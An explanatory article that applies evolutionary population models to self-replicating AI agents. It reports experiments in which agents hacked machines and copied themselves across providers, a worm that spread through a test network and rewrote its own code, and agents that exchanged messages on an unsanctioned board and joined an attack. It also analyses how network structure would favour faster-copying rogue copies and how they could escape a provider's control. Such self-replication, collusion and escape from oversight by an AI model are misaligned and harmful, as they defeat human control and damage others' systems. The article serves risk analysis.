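# How the division of AI agents across hosts and networks changes selection for faster copying

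## How a faster-copying variant takes over a population

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with software tools. It can run commands, read and write files, and log in to other computers. An agent with enough access could also copy itself by sending its files to a second machine and starting the program there. If many copies kept doing this without human control, and some copied faster than others, the faster type would make up a growing share of the population and might eventually replace the rest. Biologists call this process natural selection, and part of their extensive mathematics for it deals with population structure, meaning which individuals can replace which. Agents spread over rented cloud accounts, hijacked machines and isolated servers would have a structure too, because a copy on one machine could reach some machines easily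 and others hardly at all. No AI population is known to have evolved outside human control, so any figure for one comes from mathematical modelling.

### What selection needs

Selection requires that things copy themselves, that copies inherit differences, and that those differences affect how fast they copy. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains how software can meet these conditions in Avida, a research platform on which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a set-up in which a single program of 100 instructions starts on a 60-by-60 grid of cells. Each new copy lands in one of the eight cells around its parent and kills any program already there. Copying introduces random errors, and the programs that copy fastest replace the slower ones. *Fundamental constraints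 to the logic of living systems* recounts that in Tierra, an older system by the ecologist Tom Ray, shorter programs spread because they copied faster, and then parasites appeared that needed other programs to reproduce.

An AI agent has more parts than an Avida program, and some would vary much more readily than others. The largest part is the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that store what the model learned in training. Copying a weight file is exact, so Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces only by copying its file replicates but cannot evolve, since all its descendants are identical.

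Hintze also built small language models that reproduce with errors. Each model writes out a text, which is a program that trains a new model on the same text. Any error in the writing becomes a mutation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every altered one failed to reproduce, because nearly any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then padded the text with comments, which the computer never executes. One altered copy could still reproduce, and all 20 of its offspring carried the alteration. So language models can inherit variation, at least at this size of about 1.2 million parameters, which is a tiny fraction of a commercial model's.

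The rest of the agent is easier to change than the weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of added weights), tools, code and policies as things that could persist from copy to copy. They name rewriting, further training and merging models among the sources of change. If one copy edits its start-up script to wait less between attempts to reach a new machine, its weights stay the same, but every descendant receives the new script and the whole line copies faster. Descendants would also inherit a changed instruction about which goal to pursue, whether or not it affected copying speed.

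Such edits need not be accidental. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian inheritance with Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit improvements that the parent acquired, and with agent-directed inheritance, in which the agent decides how many variants to generate. These mechanisms affect how often useful variants appear and how good they are, but a useful variant still starts as a single copy and has to displace all the others to take over the population.

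### The Moran process

The standard model of competition between a faster-copying variant and the existing type, called the resident, is the Moran process, which keeps the population at a fixed size N. For AI agents, N is the number of hosts, where a host is a machine, or a rented share of one, that runs one copy. At the start, one host runs the variant and all the others run the resident. The variant copies itself r times as fast as the resident. The number r is its relative fitness, and s = r − 1 is its selection coefficient, so a variant that copies 10% faster has r = 1.1 and s = 0.1.

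In each step of the process described in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024), a random draw weighted by fitness picks one copy to reproduce. A second draw, with equal chances for every host, picks the host where the new copy will replace the current occupant. The population is well mixed, meaning that a new copy can land on any host. With N hosts, N steps count as one generation and replace each host's occupant once on average.

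With i variant copies present, their number rises when a variant reproduces and displaces a resident, and falls when a resident displaces a variant:

chance of a rise = ri / (ri + N − i) × (N − i) / N

chance of a fall = (N − i) / (ri + N − i) × i / N

In all other steps, a copy replaces one of its own type, so the number of each type stays the same. The chance that the variant loses a host, divided by the chance that it gains one, is always 1/r. The variant therefore has the same slight advantage however many hosts it occupies.

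The odds of takeover follow from this ratio. *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) derives them by asking how much each additional variant copy adds to the chance of eventual takeover. The second copy adds 1/r times as much as the first, the third 1/r times as much as the second, and so on. With all N hosts in the variant's hands, takeover is certain, so these contributions must sum to 1. If ρ stands for the chance that a single copy ends in takeover, then

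ρ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1, which gives ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

Biologists call a completed takeover fixation, and ρ the fixation probability. For a neutral variant (r = 1), every copy contributes equally, so ρ is 1/N. A neutral variant can still take over because random draws move its share up and down, a process called drift. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that a neutral type's probability of takeover equals its current share of the population.

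### A worked case with 10,000 copies

In a population of 10,000 copies, 1/r^N is negligible for a variant with r = 1.1, so its probability of taking over is ρ = 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Ten out of eleven such variants die out, even though they copy faster than the residents.

Faster-copying variants that die out usually do so early. When the number of copies of a lone variant first changes, it rises with probability 1.1/2.1, about 52%, and falls with probability 48%. A fall means extinction, so nearly half of these variants disappear at the first event that affects them. The probability of takeover increases quickly for the rest. In a population of 10,000 hosts, it exceeds 50% once the variant has eight copies and reaches 99% at fifty.

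The size of the whole population hardly matters to these odds, as long as it is large. The size of the advantage matters a great deal:

| Relative fitness r | Odds of takeover | Variants needed, on average, for one success | Generations for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 101 | 1,842 |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 21 | 368 |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 11 | 184 |
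| 1.2 | 16.7% | 6 | 92 |

The last column counts only the variants that succeed, so it shows what *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (2014) calls the conditional fixation time. For variants with an advantage, the formula is 2 ln N / s. Each generation multiplies the ratio of variant copies to resident copies by about r, so the logarithm of that ratio rises by about s. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same pattern, with random fluctuations around it, in a model of competing AI types. In a population of 10,000, the logarithm starts near −9.2, with one variant among the residents, and ends near +9.2, with one resident left. At 0.1 per generation, this rise of 18.4 takes 184 generations, which would be six months if a generation lasted a day or less than eight days if it lasted an hour.

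The variant's rise looks slow at the beginning and end. It needs about 46 generations to reach 1% of the population, 92 to go from 1% to 99%, and another 46 to remove the last residents, for a total of about 184. *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different approximation for large populations, (r + 1)/(r − 1) × ln N generations, which comes to 193 here. Both totals are somewhat high, because the variants that survive are mostly those that had a lucky, fast start.

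### Odds, time and the kind of winner

The same 10,000 copies could be divided into 100 clusters of 100. A cluster (biologists say deme) is a group of copies that mix freely with one another and only sometimes send copies to other clusters. The variant's chance of taking over its own cluster is still 9.1%, and doing so takes about 92 generations by the same formula. But it then makes up only 1% of the population, and its further spread depends on how copies move between clusters.

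Dividing a population can change both the odds that an advantageous variant takes over and how long the takeover lasts. Structures that raise the odds are called amplifiers of selection, and those that lower them are called suppressors. A structure that improves the odds may well slow the spread. Which effect matters more depends on how often variants appear, so Tkadlec and colleagues add the wait for a variant that will succeed to the time it then needs to spread. Suppose that in each generation one copy in a million turns into a variant with r = 1.1. The population of 10,000 then produces a variant every 100 generations and a successful one every 1,100. The wait is six times as long as the takeover, so better odds would save the most time. If one copy in 10,000 changes instead, a successful variant arises every 11 generations, and the spread takes longer than the wait.

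Population structure can also change which kind of variant takes over. In a well-mixed population only r matters, so the variant with the higher r is more likely to take over and spreads faster. In a divided population, a variant that copies quickly within its own cluster but seldom reaches others may lose to a slower-copying variant that reaches them more often.

### Would selection act on AI systems at all?

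The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. The 2026 debate started from *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published that April in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

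They do not think breeding is safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their argument that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farm animals became more docile over thousands of years because breeders could choose traits that did not affect control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which affects how easily a system can be controlled.

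The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes how close this is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and in *What Does AI Want?* he describes present systems as fully domesticated. A deployed model gains no evolutionary advantage from deceiving someone, because its propagation does not depend on the deception. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it opens a way to the ecosystem scenario.

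The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about whether reproduction will escape human control, which no population model can settle. Boudry writes of "a few million generations" of competition, whereas in the worked numbers a variant with a 10% edge takes over in fewer than 200. But a single takeover only replaces one type with a slightly faster one. Building up the drives of a wild animal would take a very long series of such replacements, unless the agents redesigned themselves in larger steps.

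*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models those larger steps. Each program designs its successors, and the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier program. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness doesn't have to rise under these rules, and it falls if each program's only successor is worse than itself. Long-run success depends on the average growth of a program's whole line of descent, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. If fitness has a ceiling and every program has some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, fitness converges on the highest reachable value. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, the population evolves both deception and ability.

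Harris's model has no spatial structure. It tracks each program's share of a single pool without assigning programs to hosts or clusters, so it makes no difference which machines the copies run on. The model also has no drift, because each share changes by exactly the expected amount. A line of descent that permanently outgrows all others by 10% therefore always takes over, whereas a single new copy with the same advantage has a one in eleven chance of doing so in the Moran process.

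## The machines and links a self-copying AI population could occupy

Models that include spatial structure usually describe a population as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. For AI agents, each point is a host, and a line from host A to host B means that a copy on A can place a new copy on B. These lines, called copying links, have a direction because a machine that can log in to another may not accept logins itself. A host with many more links than the rest is called a hub.

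A large network has too many links to map individually, but they tend to form clusters. Machines in one data centre, for example, reach each other easily and reach outside machines less often. A model can therefore describe the network by the number of clusters, their sizes, the direction of the links between them and the migration rate m, which is the chance per generation that a copy moves, or sends an offspring, to another cluster. If a cluster of 100 hosts replaces each occupant once a day on average, it makes about 700 new copies a week. If one of those 700 ends up in a different cluster, m is 1 in 700, or about 0.0014.

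Agents can also have message links, which let them exchange data but not install copies. Two agents that post to the same website have a message link even if neither can reach the other's machine. The same hosts can therefore form one network for copying and a very different one for messages.

### Copying from one machine to the next

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a "rogue replication" threat in 2024. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, then built RepliBench to test the abilities such agents would need, including obtaining model weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and acquiring money or computing power. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a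 better than even chance of solving a task within ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. But RepliBench tests each ability separately, so an agent never has to complete the whole sequence.

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research combined the steps. They told an agent to break into a second machine, copy a language model and its harness (the software that lets the model run commands) there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

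| Model running the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
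| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight (anyone can download them), copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude and GPT rates therefore measure how well those models install another model, not how fast a line of descent would grow. A Qwen copy installed by Opus 4.6 inherits none of Opus's skill and would spread at Qwen's rate.

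Refusals also affect selection. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. The models' refusal rates depended partly on how the researchers framed the task. If each copy passes its instruction to the next, a change in wording that reduced refusals would be a heritable difference in copying speed.

In the best-known run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines rented from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to the agent on the first machine and did not intervene again. Each copy installed the next, and the three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The machines formed a one-way chain, which the researchers set up by giving each machine the address of the next. The run shows that a copying link can cross providers and continents, but it did not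 test how many such links a copy would find if it had to search for them.

In another series of runs, the researchers measured how reliably Qwen3.5-122B-A10B continues a chain. They saved machines that earlier copies had set up and started the next round from them. The success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third, with different targets in each round. With one try per round, a chain would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, but copies without a supervisor could try again.

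Palisade also published a simulator that chains the measured success rates and copying times. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Opus 4.6 reaches 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulation, so their number doubles about every 53 minutes. It assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. To chain Opus's results, the simulator must also assume that every replica is as capable as Opus, although the copies that Opus installed in the experiment ran Qwen.

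Real targets would be scarcer and harder to enter than the test machines. The researchers planted one easy flaw in each test machine, left out defences such as intrusion detection, and told the agent which machine to attack. Each copy also needed a machine with enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, badly secured machines with enough GPUs.

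In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, several outside experts say that copying a model across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious because the files are so large. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, take up about 119 gigabytes. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence adds that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is not currently feasible because of the resources it needs. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI, and that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies need a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The objection about file size is stronger for an ordinary office network than for a data centre full of AI workloads, where most of the suitable GPUs are.

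The size of the weights would also help divide the population into clusters. Copying 119 gigabytes takes about a minute and a half at 10 gigabits per second, a speed typical of a data centre's internal network, but more than two and a half hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Copies would therefore multiply faster within a data centre than between distant sites, even if every machine were equally easy to enter.

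In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent had the new machine download the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of transferring them directly. No one had suggested this. A copy made this way gets the published weights even if its parent has altered its own, but it would still inherit changes to the harness or the instruction.

### A worm on 33 machines

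A chain with one target per copy cannot show how a population branches. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among many targets. Their worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into a closed network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's mix of servers, workstations and small devices. Five of the machines counted as GPU hosts, and the other 28 had no GPU.

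Each run began with one agent outside the target machines. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs. Guan and colleagues count each hop away from the starting machine as a generation, which differs from the unit of time in the Moran process.

The number of occupied machines grew roughly linearly at first and then levelled off. In the Palisade simulator, each copy keeps producing offspring at the same rate, so growth is exponential and 33 machines would fill in under five hours. With linear growth, the number of occupied machines rises at a steady rate however many copies are at work, so the average copy produces fewer and fewer offspring. Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining hosts. Only 44% of attempts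 to take control of a machine succeeded, and different copies retried the difficult machines until one copy got in.

These conditions favoured the worm in some ways. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none ran active defences. The researchers also gave all copies a shared pool of GPUs, so the main runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model. Guan and colleagues warn that the worm may have spread faster than an attacker with one GPU machine could achieve. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm fully installed itself, including its model, in 69% of 32 attempts.

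The worm's most important feature for a theory of selection is that its copies did not compete for the same host. An agent reserved a target before attacking it and skipped machines that already had a copy. The worm was filling empty hosts, whereas in the Moran process every new copy replaces an old one. A faster variant can gain share while empty hosts remain, but once the network is full, it can spread only by evicting other copies or moving into hosts that become vacant.

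The runs also did not set two competing types against each other, so they give no value for relative fitness r. The copies could still have come to differ, because on several occasions an agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although Guan and colleagues had not told it to improve itself.

### Small models on household devices

Most internet-connected devices lack a GPU as large as those used in these experiments. But Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that small models might be months away from copying themselves across smart ovens, cheap Android TV boxes and similar devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps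 removed. Anthropic expects small models to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by a security company, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of an emulated network in four of five trials. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, set up another small model on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B took 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices, and that a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, would need 71 to 150 hours. In Palisade's chain, each hop took less than an hour.

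Press reports differ on how fast such a population would double. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* gives a doubling time of days, while Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives roughly a day. The preparation times fit the slower figure better. Gulf News also reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real households.

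When devices are too weak to run an agent alone, a host may be a group of devices. Anthropic ran a single Gemma4-26B-A4B model across 15 TV boxes, each of which did part of the computation. If each agent needs 15 boxes, then 15,000 hijacked boxes hold 1,000 agents, so the population size N is 1,000. A new copy would also need 15 available boxes that can exchange data quickly.

### What message links change

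Message links let the 15 TV boxes work as one agent, and Guan and colleagues' worm also relied on such links. A copy on a weak machine could not run a language model, so it sent requests to a GPU host and acted on the responses. If one GPU host failed, the requests went to another. The main runs used the shared pool in place of these hosts, but in the worm's intended design, 28 of the 33 machines would depend on at most five others for their reasoning, apart from any GPU machines outside the network. Those five would be hubs for messages but not necessarily for copying, since a copy on a weak machine could still install new copies elsewhere.

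Message links can also cancel a variant's advantage. In the worm, each copy put any login details it found into a store that all copies could read. A copy that was better at finding them helped the others as much as itself, so all copies spread faster and the finder's relative fitness hardly changed.

In an Anthropic experiment, copies of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, Digital Trends reports. If copies with the notes competed with copies without them, and nothing else affected their copying speed, r would be 84/45 = 1.87. In the well-mixed Moran model, a single copy with the notes would then have a 46% chance of taking over. If the first such copy posted its notes where all could read them, r would return to 1 and its chance of takeover would fall to 1/N.

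More communication does not always help. Red Code reports that performance did not measurably improve when Anthropic gave Qwen3.5-9B access to the much stronger Opus 4.8 as an adviser.

Agents can create message links that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A graph of the intended set-up would have about 1,200 unconnected points, but the board connected the agents that used it. These figures do not show that any agent copied itself, so the incident is evidence only about message links.

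For some agents, the difference between a message and a copy is small. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. It explains that such an agent only has to copy the text files to reproduce, which is far easier than moving a model's weights. A message board that accepts files could carry them. If another agent loaded the files in place of its own, or started a second agent from them, the message link would become a copying link.

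Agents that call a hosted model depend more on outside resources than agents that carry their own weights. If they all send their requests to one commercial provider, that provider is a message hub and could stop them all by closing their accounts, although their files would remain. Variants that use the same model can differ in their instructions, memories and tools, but none can gain an advantage from better weights. An agent that switched to an open-weight model on a hijacked GPU host would escape the provider's control, but to copy itself to another such host, it would need a link with enough capacity to transfer the weights.

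### Cloud accounts, botnets and isolated servers as graphs

None of these experiments measured the layout of a self-copying population outside a laboratory, so the table uses assumed round numbers for a population of 10,000 hosts.

| Setting | Clusters | Migration rate m | Copying links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud accounts | 100 accounts of 100 hosts | 0.001 | Free within an account, often one-way between accounts |
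| Botnet with one installing server | One server and 9,999 devices | Not applicable | One-way, from the server to each device |
| Botnet whose devices copy directly | One cluster of 10,000 | Not applicable | From any device to nearly any other |
| Isolated servers | 100 closed networks of 100 hosts | 0 to 0.0001 | Free within a network, rare or absent between networks |

**Rented cloud accounts.** An agent that controls an account can start new machines in it within minutes and copy itself to them over a fast network. To spread beyond the account, it has to get into someone else's or open a new one, which usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. An m of 0.001 means that each account of 100 hosts sends out one copy every ten generations. The agent that opens a second account has the login details for it, but the copies there may have none for the first, so links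 between accounts would often run one way. If only one agent in each account has permission to start machines, that agent is a hub.

Money limits the number of hosts. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, the GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs, at $1 to $2 an hour. At that rate, 100 copies would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day, and 10,000 copies would cost $240,000 to $480,000. The two H100 GPUs that run the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B cost $5 to $8 an hour. Copies that earned or stole too little to pay the rent would lose their hosts, and a variant that used cheaper hardware could spread further on the same budget.

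Accounts with the same provider also share a risk, because the provider can close many of them at once. This matters more when the population is concentrated at fewer providers. If 60% of the copies ran at one provider and 20% at each of two others, the chance that two randomly chosen copies shared a provider would be 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%. If the copies were split equally among the three providers, the chance would be 33%. By this measure, the uneven population is as concentrated as one split equally among about 2.3 providers.

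**Botnets.** A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under common control. People usually classify botnets by how commands travel. In a centrally commanded botnet, every device takes orders from one server or a small group of servers. In a peer-to-peer botnet, devices pass orders to one another, so removing one server does not stop the rest from receiving them. These categories describe the links that carry messages, which can be quite different from the links along which the software copies itself.

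Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat to household devices less novel than it seems. Older botnets offer a guide to how a self-copying AI population might be structured. Mirai spread through cameras and home routers in 2016. Infected devices searched for further victims and reported them to a server, and a separate central machine installed the program on those victims. Every new copy came from that machine, so a change to the program there would have reached every new victim, while a change on one infected camera would not have been passed on. With the WannaCry worm of 2017, each infected computer copied the program directly to others. Guan and colleagues note that it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

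If devices copy directly to each other and search the whole internet for targets, almost any device can reach almost any exposed one. The population is then close to well mixed for copying, even if commands come from a single server. Home networks complicate this a little, because devices behind the same router can often reach each other while the router shields them from outside. But these clusters would contain only a handful of suitable devices each.

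Peer-to-peer links would matter more if agents accepted software updates from their neighbours. A variant could then replace the program on the devices in its contact list, and those devices could pass it on. Copies would travel over the same links as commands, so a variant would have to cross the network neighbour by neighbour. If the agents accepted only updates signed with the operator's secret key, a changed copy could not spread this way.

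**Isolated servers.** A closed network with no outgoing copying links has m = 0. A variant can take over the whole network but cannot spread beyond it, whatever its relative fitness. Guan and colleagues isolated their test network with controls outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not alter them. They ran each of the 15 trials as a separate population, so a useful change in one trial could not spread to another.

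Most isolated servers still need software updates or data from outside. If new files can enter but nothing can leave, a copy can arrive from outside, while variants that arise inside stay there. If one supplier updates all the servers, it is a hub with only outward links, and a copy hidden in an update could enter many closed networks that have no links with one another. Where people occasionally carry files between networks by hand, links may run both ways but remain slow. In a network of 100 hosts, an m of 0.0001 corresponds to one copy leaving every 100 generations. If a generation takes a day, between three and four copies leave each year, and each must still reach a suitable host and survive there.

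## How hubs and one-way links change the odds of takeover

A variant that copies 10% faster has a 9.1% chance of takeover if a new copy can land on any host. In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak dropped that condition and put each individual on one node of a graph, which started the field of evolutionary graph theory. In their version of the Moran process, a draw weighted by fitness still picks the copy that reproduces. A second draw picks one of the copying links out of its host, and the new copy replaces the occupant at the other end. Biologists call this birth–death updating because reproduction comes before removal. Results can be very different if a host falls vacant first and neighbouring copies compete to fill it.

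Each link from one host to another has a weight, which is the chance that a copy made on the first host goes to the second. The weights of all links out of a host add up to 1. If an agent picks at random among 20 reachable hosts, the link to each one has a weight of 1/20.

### Temperature and the isothermal theorem

Some hosts receive new copies much more often than others. The temperature of a host measures this by adding up the weights of the links that lead into it. With w(i, j) as the weight of the link from host i to host j, the temperature of host j is

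T(j) = w(1, j) + w(2, j) + … + w(N, j).

If all copies are equally fast, T is the average number of times per generation that a new copy replaces a host's occupant. In the terms of *Moran graphs*, EvoLudo's wiki page on these models, a host is hot if its occupant changes often and cold if it rarely changes. The average temperature is always 1 because every host sends out a total weight of 1.

In a botnet whose devices copy only to the neighbours on their contact lists, most devices might have ten neighbours. A device with five such neighbours then has a temperature of 5 × 1/10 = 0.5, and a device with 20 has a temperature of 2. An agent on the second device lasts a quarter as long on average, so a variant that starts there has less time to spread. On a two-way network of this kind, a neutral variant's chance of takeover is inversely proportional to the number of links its starting host has,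 so it is four times as likely to take over from the device with five neighbours as from the one with 20.

If every host has the same temperature, the variant's odds are exactly those of a well-mixed population. Lieberman and colleagues call this the isothermal theorem. The proof only has to keep track of how many hosts run the variant:

1. The number of variant copies rises when a variant copies itself across a link to a resident's host. The chance of this is proportional to r times the total weight of the links from variant hosts to resident hosts.
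2. The number falls when a resident copies itself onto a variant's host. The chance of this is proportional to the total weight of the links from resident hosts to variant hosts.
3. Every host sends out a total weight of 1 and, if all temperatures are equal, also receives 1. For the variant hosts as a group, total outgoing weight therefore equals total incoming weight.
4. Links between two variant hosts count equally towards both totals. Without them, the weight leading out of the group still equals the weight leading into it.

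The number of variant copies is therefore r times as likely to rise as to fall, wherever those copies are. The same ratio holds in the well-mixed Moran process, and the formula for the odds of takeover follows from this ratio alone.

In a ring of 10,000 hosts, for example, the descendants of one variant occupy an unbroken stretch, so their number can change only at its two ends. At each end, the variant copies outwards r times as often as the neighbouring resident copies inwards. In a square grid that wraps around at the edges, the border between the types is longer and more ragged, but every link across it has equal weight in both directions. A one-way ring, in which each host copies only to the next, is also isothermal because every host has one link in and one link out. On all three networks, a variant with r = 1.1 has a 9.1% chance of takeover, though the time it needs can differ greatly.

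The theorem's converse also holds, so no other network gives the well-mixed odds from every starting position. But Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel showed in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes* (2015) that if removal comes before copying, the theorem holds only for variants that differ in how long they survive, not in how fast they copy.

### Why a star favours faster copying

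A star is about as far from isothermal as a two-way network can be. One host (the hub) has two-way links with all the others (the leaves), which have no links with each other. Every copy made on a leaf goes to the hub, and every copy made on the hub goes to a random leaf.

Suppose the star has n leaves, where n is large, and i of them run the variant. In one generation, the leaves send about n copies to the hub, while the hub makes only about one copy itself. The hub's occupant therefore changes many times between one copy leaving the hub and the next. When the hub does make a copy, its occupant is whatever type arrived last. Variant leaves send copies r times as often as resident leaves, so this occupant is a variant with probability

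ri / (ri + n − i).

A variant on the hub also copies itself r times as fast as a resident there would. Its offspring adds to the number of variant leaves if it lands on one of the n − i resident leaves. Up to a common factor, the rates at which the variant gains and loses leaves are

gain: r × ri / (ri + n − i) × (n − i) / n

loss: (n − i) / (ri + n − i) × i / n

The gain divided by the loss is r² because the variant has its advantage once when it copies into the hub and again when it copies out. It therefore spreads among the leaves as it would in a well-mixed population if its fitness were r². *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* reaches the same limit by solving the full set of equations for the star. For r = 1.1, r² is 1.21, and the chance of takeover is 1 − 1/1.21, or about 17.4%.

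| Relative fitness r | Odds in a large well-mixed population | Odds in a large star |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% |

*Asymptotic expression for the fixation probability of a mutant in star graphs* (Chalub, 2014) shows that a large star multiplies an advantageous variant's chance of takeover by (r + 1)/r, compared with a well-mixed population. This factor is nearly 2 for a slight advantage but only 1.5 for r = 2. The paper also gives an exact formula for stars of any size. For r = 1.1, the chance is 17.0% with 100 hosts, already close to the limit for large stars. With ten hosts it is 18.2%, compared with 14.8% in a well-mixed population of ten.

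The star also makes slower variants less likely to take over. A variant with r = 0.9 has about three chances in a million of taking over a well-mixed population of 100 hosts. In a star of the same size, Chalub's formula gives about one chance in four billion.

These figures are averages over a randomly chosen starting host, which in a large star is almost always a leaf. A variant that starts on the hub has to copy itself before a copy from a leaf replaces it. In a star of 10,000 hosts, a variant with r = 1.1 does this about once in 9,000 attempts, and its chance of takeover from the hub is about one in 52,000. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025) finds that the hub of a ten-node star becomes a better starting point when more of the steps begin with a removal.

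The doubling also occurs only if the agent on the hub does its own copying. If the hub is only a store of files, and a scheduler installs the current files on a random leaf once an hour, a faster variant still reaches the store more often but spreads from there no faster than a resident. The ratio of gains to losses then drops from r² to r, and the odds return to 9.1%.

Real networks are rarely perfect stars, but in many of them a few nodes have most of the links. Lieberman and colleagues simulated such networks, called scale-free, with 100 nodes. Variants with a slight advantage did almost as well as on a star, while much fitter variants did little better than in a well-mixed population. Pavlogiannis, Tkadlec and colleagues report in *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory* (2018) that randomly constructed networks do not amplify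 selection when the population is large, unless copies are more likely to spread along some links than others. In a large botnet with randomly filled contact lists, the faster variant's chance of taking over would probably stay close to 9.1%.

### Networks with a single source

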